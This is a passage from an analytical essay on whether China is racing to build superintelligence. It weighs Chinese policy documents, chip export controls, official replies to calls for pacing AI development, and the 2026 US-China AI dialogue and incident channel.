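The spokesperson was defending China's own new limits on rare earth exports, so she had a reason to present the United States as the aggressor. A government that felt secure might say the same things to win sympathy abroad. Beijing's policies are stronger evidence, and they show that Chinese leaders regard dependence on American chips as dangerous. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, and put integrated circuits first on the list. Beijing has also kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of the country, even though this seriously hampers its own AI companies.

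Chinese leaders have also made it easier to respond in kind. In April 2026 China issued regulations on supply-chain security that combine its export controls with its powers against foreign sanctions, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. These measures support the critics' claim that China sees US export controls as a threat. But they don't show that China is trying to build a superintelligence, because a government can have other reasons to build chip factories and restrict minerals.

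### The evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found little evidence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the Chinese government was seeking superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage over the United States. He argued that American claims to the contrary could help create the race they described. Triolo takes a similar view in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) and expects an AI race to have "no winners, many losers". A year later, Rendall and colleagues still thought China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

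China's main AI policy is a plan to get people to use the technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI Plus initiative in August 2025. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, lists its six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and international cooperation. They cover uses such as AI teachers, care for the elderly and city management, and none of the six is the pursuit of AI more capable than people.

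Some Chinese scholars defend this approach as the better strategy. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di writes that America is pursuing "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, while China prefers specialised systems that bring practical returns. He expects the American AI boom to end like the dot-com bubble. He also wants China to compete hard, using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. In her introduction to the essay, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the leadership has so far seemed to favour the pragmatic path. But she thinks Xi has his own "messianic" belief that AI can fix all the country's problems.

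Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that China is better at scaling up inventions than at making the original breakthrough, so he would have the state create demand for AI applications rather than spend heavily on basic research. According to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he sees the contest as existential because it will help decide whether the world runs on "universal values" or contains several civilisations. Even so, he wants China to maintain approximate parity with the United States rather than try to crush it.

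A shortage of chips may also explain the Chinese focus on applications. Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress" because of limits on their industry as well as Beijing's policy, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The shortage is one of those limits. A laboratory that lacks the chips for the largest training runs has good reason to work on cheaper models and practical uses, whatever its founder would like to do. If the shortage explains most of the difference, chip controls have kept China out of a race to superintelligence, and relaxing them could let it join. But the preference for applications is older than the controls. China's 2017 AI plan already set targets for the size of its AI industry, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

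### The evidence that it has begun to

Several Chinese laboratories say they want to build artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that this was his company's goal. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors it was his company's primary goal. At Alibaba's cloud conference that September, he called artificial general intelligence a certainty and only the first step towards a superintelligence that surpasses people.

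These statements show that some of the people in charge of China's best models share the ambitions of their American counterparts. They are weaker evidence of the state's ambitions. Alibaba rents out computing power, so a speech that promises enormous demand for AI also promotes its business, and Liang needed to attract researchers who could have worked for richer companies. Neither man presented his goal as an answer to American export controls. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI's success seems more likely to have inspired him than a speech by an American national security adviser.

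In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, also used the term when it called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to the prevention of its risks. Beijing's city government followed in May with measures to promote the same technology. Translators often render the Chinese phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe a chatbot. The two meanings suggest very different ambitions, and officials may not have had to decide which one they intended.

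In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". In Cowhig's translation, he says that China must treat AI as a strategic industry, mobilise resources across the whole country and achieve a "systemic leap" in its capabilities. These statements can support the view that China is racing, but in the same passage Chen also calls for self-reliance and "an application-oriented approach", and he makes security the minimum requirement. He describes a contest that China intends to win, or at least not to lose, but he does not name superintelligence as the goal.

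Part of AI Plus is closer to the American idea of a race than its list of everyday uses suggests. Its science section covers automated research and engineering, and Chinese laboratories could use the same tools to speed up AI development itself. A country that sets out only to apply AI to science might therefore reach the capabilities that worry Amodei without deciding to race for them.

Huang's goal of approximate parity could have a similar result, because a country that wants only to keep pace has to speed up when its rival does. If American companies automated their research and began to widen their lead, a Chinese government seeking parity would have almost as much reason to hurry as one seeking a lead.

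### How much public texts reveal

What Chinese officials and founders of AI companies say about their ambitions is weaker evidence than it seems. Officials have reason to play down their ambitions, since an open plan to build superintelligence first would strengthen the American case for tighter controls. Talk of superintelligence attracts staff and investors, which gives founders a reason to exaggerate.

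Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Chinese leaders have secretly decided to race to superintelligence. The analyst also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they would publish plans stressing applications if they had not decided to race, and a 60 per cent chance if they had. After reading such plans, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 22 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the plans can't settle the question because a secretive government might publish them in either case.

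Plans written for Chinese officials are better evidence of Chinese policy than speeches to foreigners, because provinces and ministries act on the plans. If the State Council tells a province to put AI in its hospitals, the province spends money on doing so. A secret programme would have to run alongside such projects and compete with them for chips.

China's treatment of the H200 is better evidence of how its government sees the race than any of the texts. Beijing left 600,000 of these chips in a Hong Kong warehouse to protect Huawei's sales, giving up some progress in AI models to strengthen its chip industry. It would hardly have done this if it thought the next two or three years would decide who controlled the world, which suggests that it expects a long contest. It could still change its mind. Chinese laboratories also have little compute to spare, so we can't tell what the government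 would do if they had plenty.

### Chinese replies to Amodei's call for pacing

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026. Two days later, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about it. Guo answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, KPBS reports. He also called for open, inclusive AI development that benefits everyone. He did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did.

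The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from a *Global Times* editorial published the day before Guo spoke. It is sometimes attributed to Xi Jinping, but KPBS quotes it from the newspaper. Headlines such as *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) make this mistake easy, because "Beijing" can mean the president, a ministry or a newspaper the party controls. The *Global Times* is known for being more combative than Chinese diplomats. Its editorials show what the party is happy for people to read, but they don't commit the government to anything. The Decoder had already used the phrase in June.

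The editorial complained mainly that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to use technological barriers and control over regulation to keep Washington dominant. The accusation was easy to make because Amodei's plan combined global pacing with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Separately, China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American security agencies' charge of malicious distillation by accusing the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

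This gives some support to Falcucci's view that the essay's framing damaged its offer. The Foreign Ministry objected to the alarm about China and the newspaper objected to the controls, but neither gave a reason why mutual pacing would be bad for China. Beijing might still have objected if Amodei had left out the controls, however. Chinese officials have long favoured global rules over which developing countries have a large say, and they would probably have disliked an American company's plan for democracies to agree among themselves first.

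### Chen Yixin's article on AI threats

The day after Amodei's essay, an official magazine published Chen's article on AI and national security. He didn't mention the American calls to slow down, and there was no sign that the timing was coordinated, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The article is better read as a statement of existing policy than as a reply.

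Chen's first concern was the party's hold on power. He warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to invent political rumours and divide society, that foreign intelligence agencies could use it to collect secrets, and that it had made cyberattacks much easier. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

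Chen's article also addressed export controls, warning that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to impose technology controls, monopolise industry standards and build closed systems. This echoed a speech Xi gave in July, according to Business Standard. So China's security minister objects both to the controls and to what American AI can already do. Supporters of the controls can take this as evidence that a large American lead would alarm Beijing even if Washington sold China every chip it wanted. Critics can answer that the controls show Beijing how the United States intends to use the lead.

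Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that Chen, China's spy chief, warned mainly about what people hostile to the party could do with AI, whereas American warnings have focused on the danger that it could escape human control. This difference matters for any agreement to slow down, because a danger encourages mutual restraint only if both governments fear it. Chen's job is to protect the party, so he naturally puts political threats first, and other Chinese officials may weigh them differently. But his remedy was more party supervision of AI, which China can have without anyone's cooperation. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the newspaper that Beijing saw AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" and would never trade political security for a safety agreement.

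### The talks of 2026

Chinese and American officials still discussed AI in trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and the official account described the exchanges as candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

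The White House called the two countries' dialogue on AI the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. President Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean that the talks concern systems far more capable than people. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

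Describing his hopes for the next round of talks on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

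Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a CNBC television interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi in more general terms (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

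| | Washington's version | Beijing's version |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Warning channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Result in Shenzhen** | Humans take part in all military decisions that use AI, and AI does not carry out major military actions alone | The two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

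If both governments mean what Bessent said, the Shenzhen understanding is wider than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two accounts of it don't match, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether a human or a program had chosen a target. The two governments also still had to settle the details of the warning channel. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology.

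In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan suggested accidents that cause serious harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake in a crisis, but it would not slow anyone's research.

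### What China has asked for on chips

China's requests have changed with its needs. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. The memory would help China make its own chips, and Beijing showed much less interest in buying finished chips from Nvidia.

By November 2026 Beijing mainly wanted Washington to stop expanding its chip controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. The rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi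 Show Warmth at APEC*, but China's official summary of the meeting didn't mention chips. Xi said the two sides should manage differences they couldn't yet resolve.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Beijing was trying to use Xi's friendship with Trump to stop what she calls a "spiral of additional export controls". In *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, she told The Straits Times that Chinese officials blamed the latest measures on divisions within the American administration. They had some reason to, since Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the trip, telling reporters that "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", while Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. Trump also suggested the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell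 chips in two or three years, once better ones existed, but Bessent said the controls on advanced chips would stay.

### Whether a country under controls refuses to talk

China kept meeting the United States while the chip controls tightened, which contradicts the simplest version of the critics' prediction. The meetings didn't depend on Trump and Xi's friendship, since the two governments held their first formal talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation used those talks to complain about American restrictions. Two months later China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control, but it cited American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason.

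Critics more often predict that China won't believe a later American offer of restraint. The 2026 talks don't test that prediction, because Washington hasn't offered to slow its AI development or lift any controls in return for Chinese limits. A warning channel is useful even to governments that distrust each other, and it leaves both free to race. A better test would be for an American government to propose something like Amodei's waiting period and let China check whether American companies kept to it.

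Chris McGuire thinks the limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. In remarks to a panel quoted by VOA, he said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. This is consistent with the argument for negotiating from strength, but a simpler explanation for China's willingness to talk is that it wanted to extend its trade truce and prevent new controls, and a dialogue on AI required it to give up almost nothing.

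### Who gains from talk of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even before a race started, by discouraging cooperation and making people more willing to neglect safety. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies as power brokers in the contest between the two countries.

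Some of the most prominent claims about a race have come from people who stood to gain from them. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang placed a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied AI training data and sold services to the American military. The investor Marc Andreessen used the danger of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

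A claim can be true even when the person making it has a financial interest in it, and those interests differ. Nvidia gains from sales to China and has argued against the controls. Less than two months after his advertisement, Wang helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that China would sabotage an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. Chinese companies also benefit from rivalry. Huawei gets customers when Beijing keeps Nvidia out, and Chinese laboratories can point to their American rivals when they ask for subsidies.

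Talk of a race has had its most visible effect in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. According to KPBS, in September 2026 Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. An American company that doesn't want regulation can therefore get officials to listen by citing China, whatever Chinese leaders intend.

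The evidence that such talk changed Chinese aims is much weaker. China's 2017 plan already described AI as a new focus of international competition. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game invented in China, and the match made a strong impression there. The government also has domestic reasons to want AI, including slower economic growth and an ageing population. All of these factors predate the chip controls, and most predate the present American debate about superintelligence.

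American statements, such as Howard Lutnick's remark about "addicted" developers, do seem to have made China less willing to rely on American suppliers. But buying fewer American chips leaves Chinese laboratories with less compute. American models may have more effect than American speeches on how fast Beijing wants to develop AI. Chen Yixin named two models that he considered dangerous, and a government that aims for parity has to respond to what American models can do.
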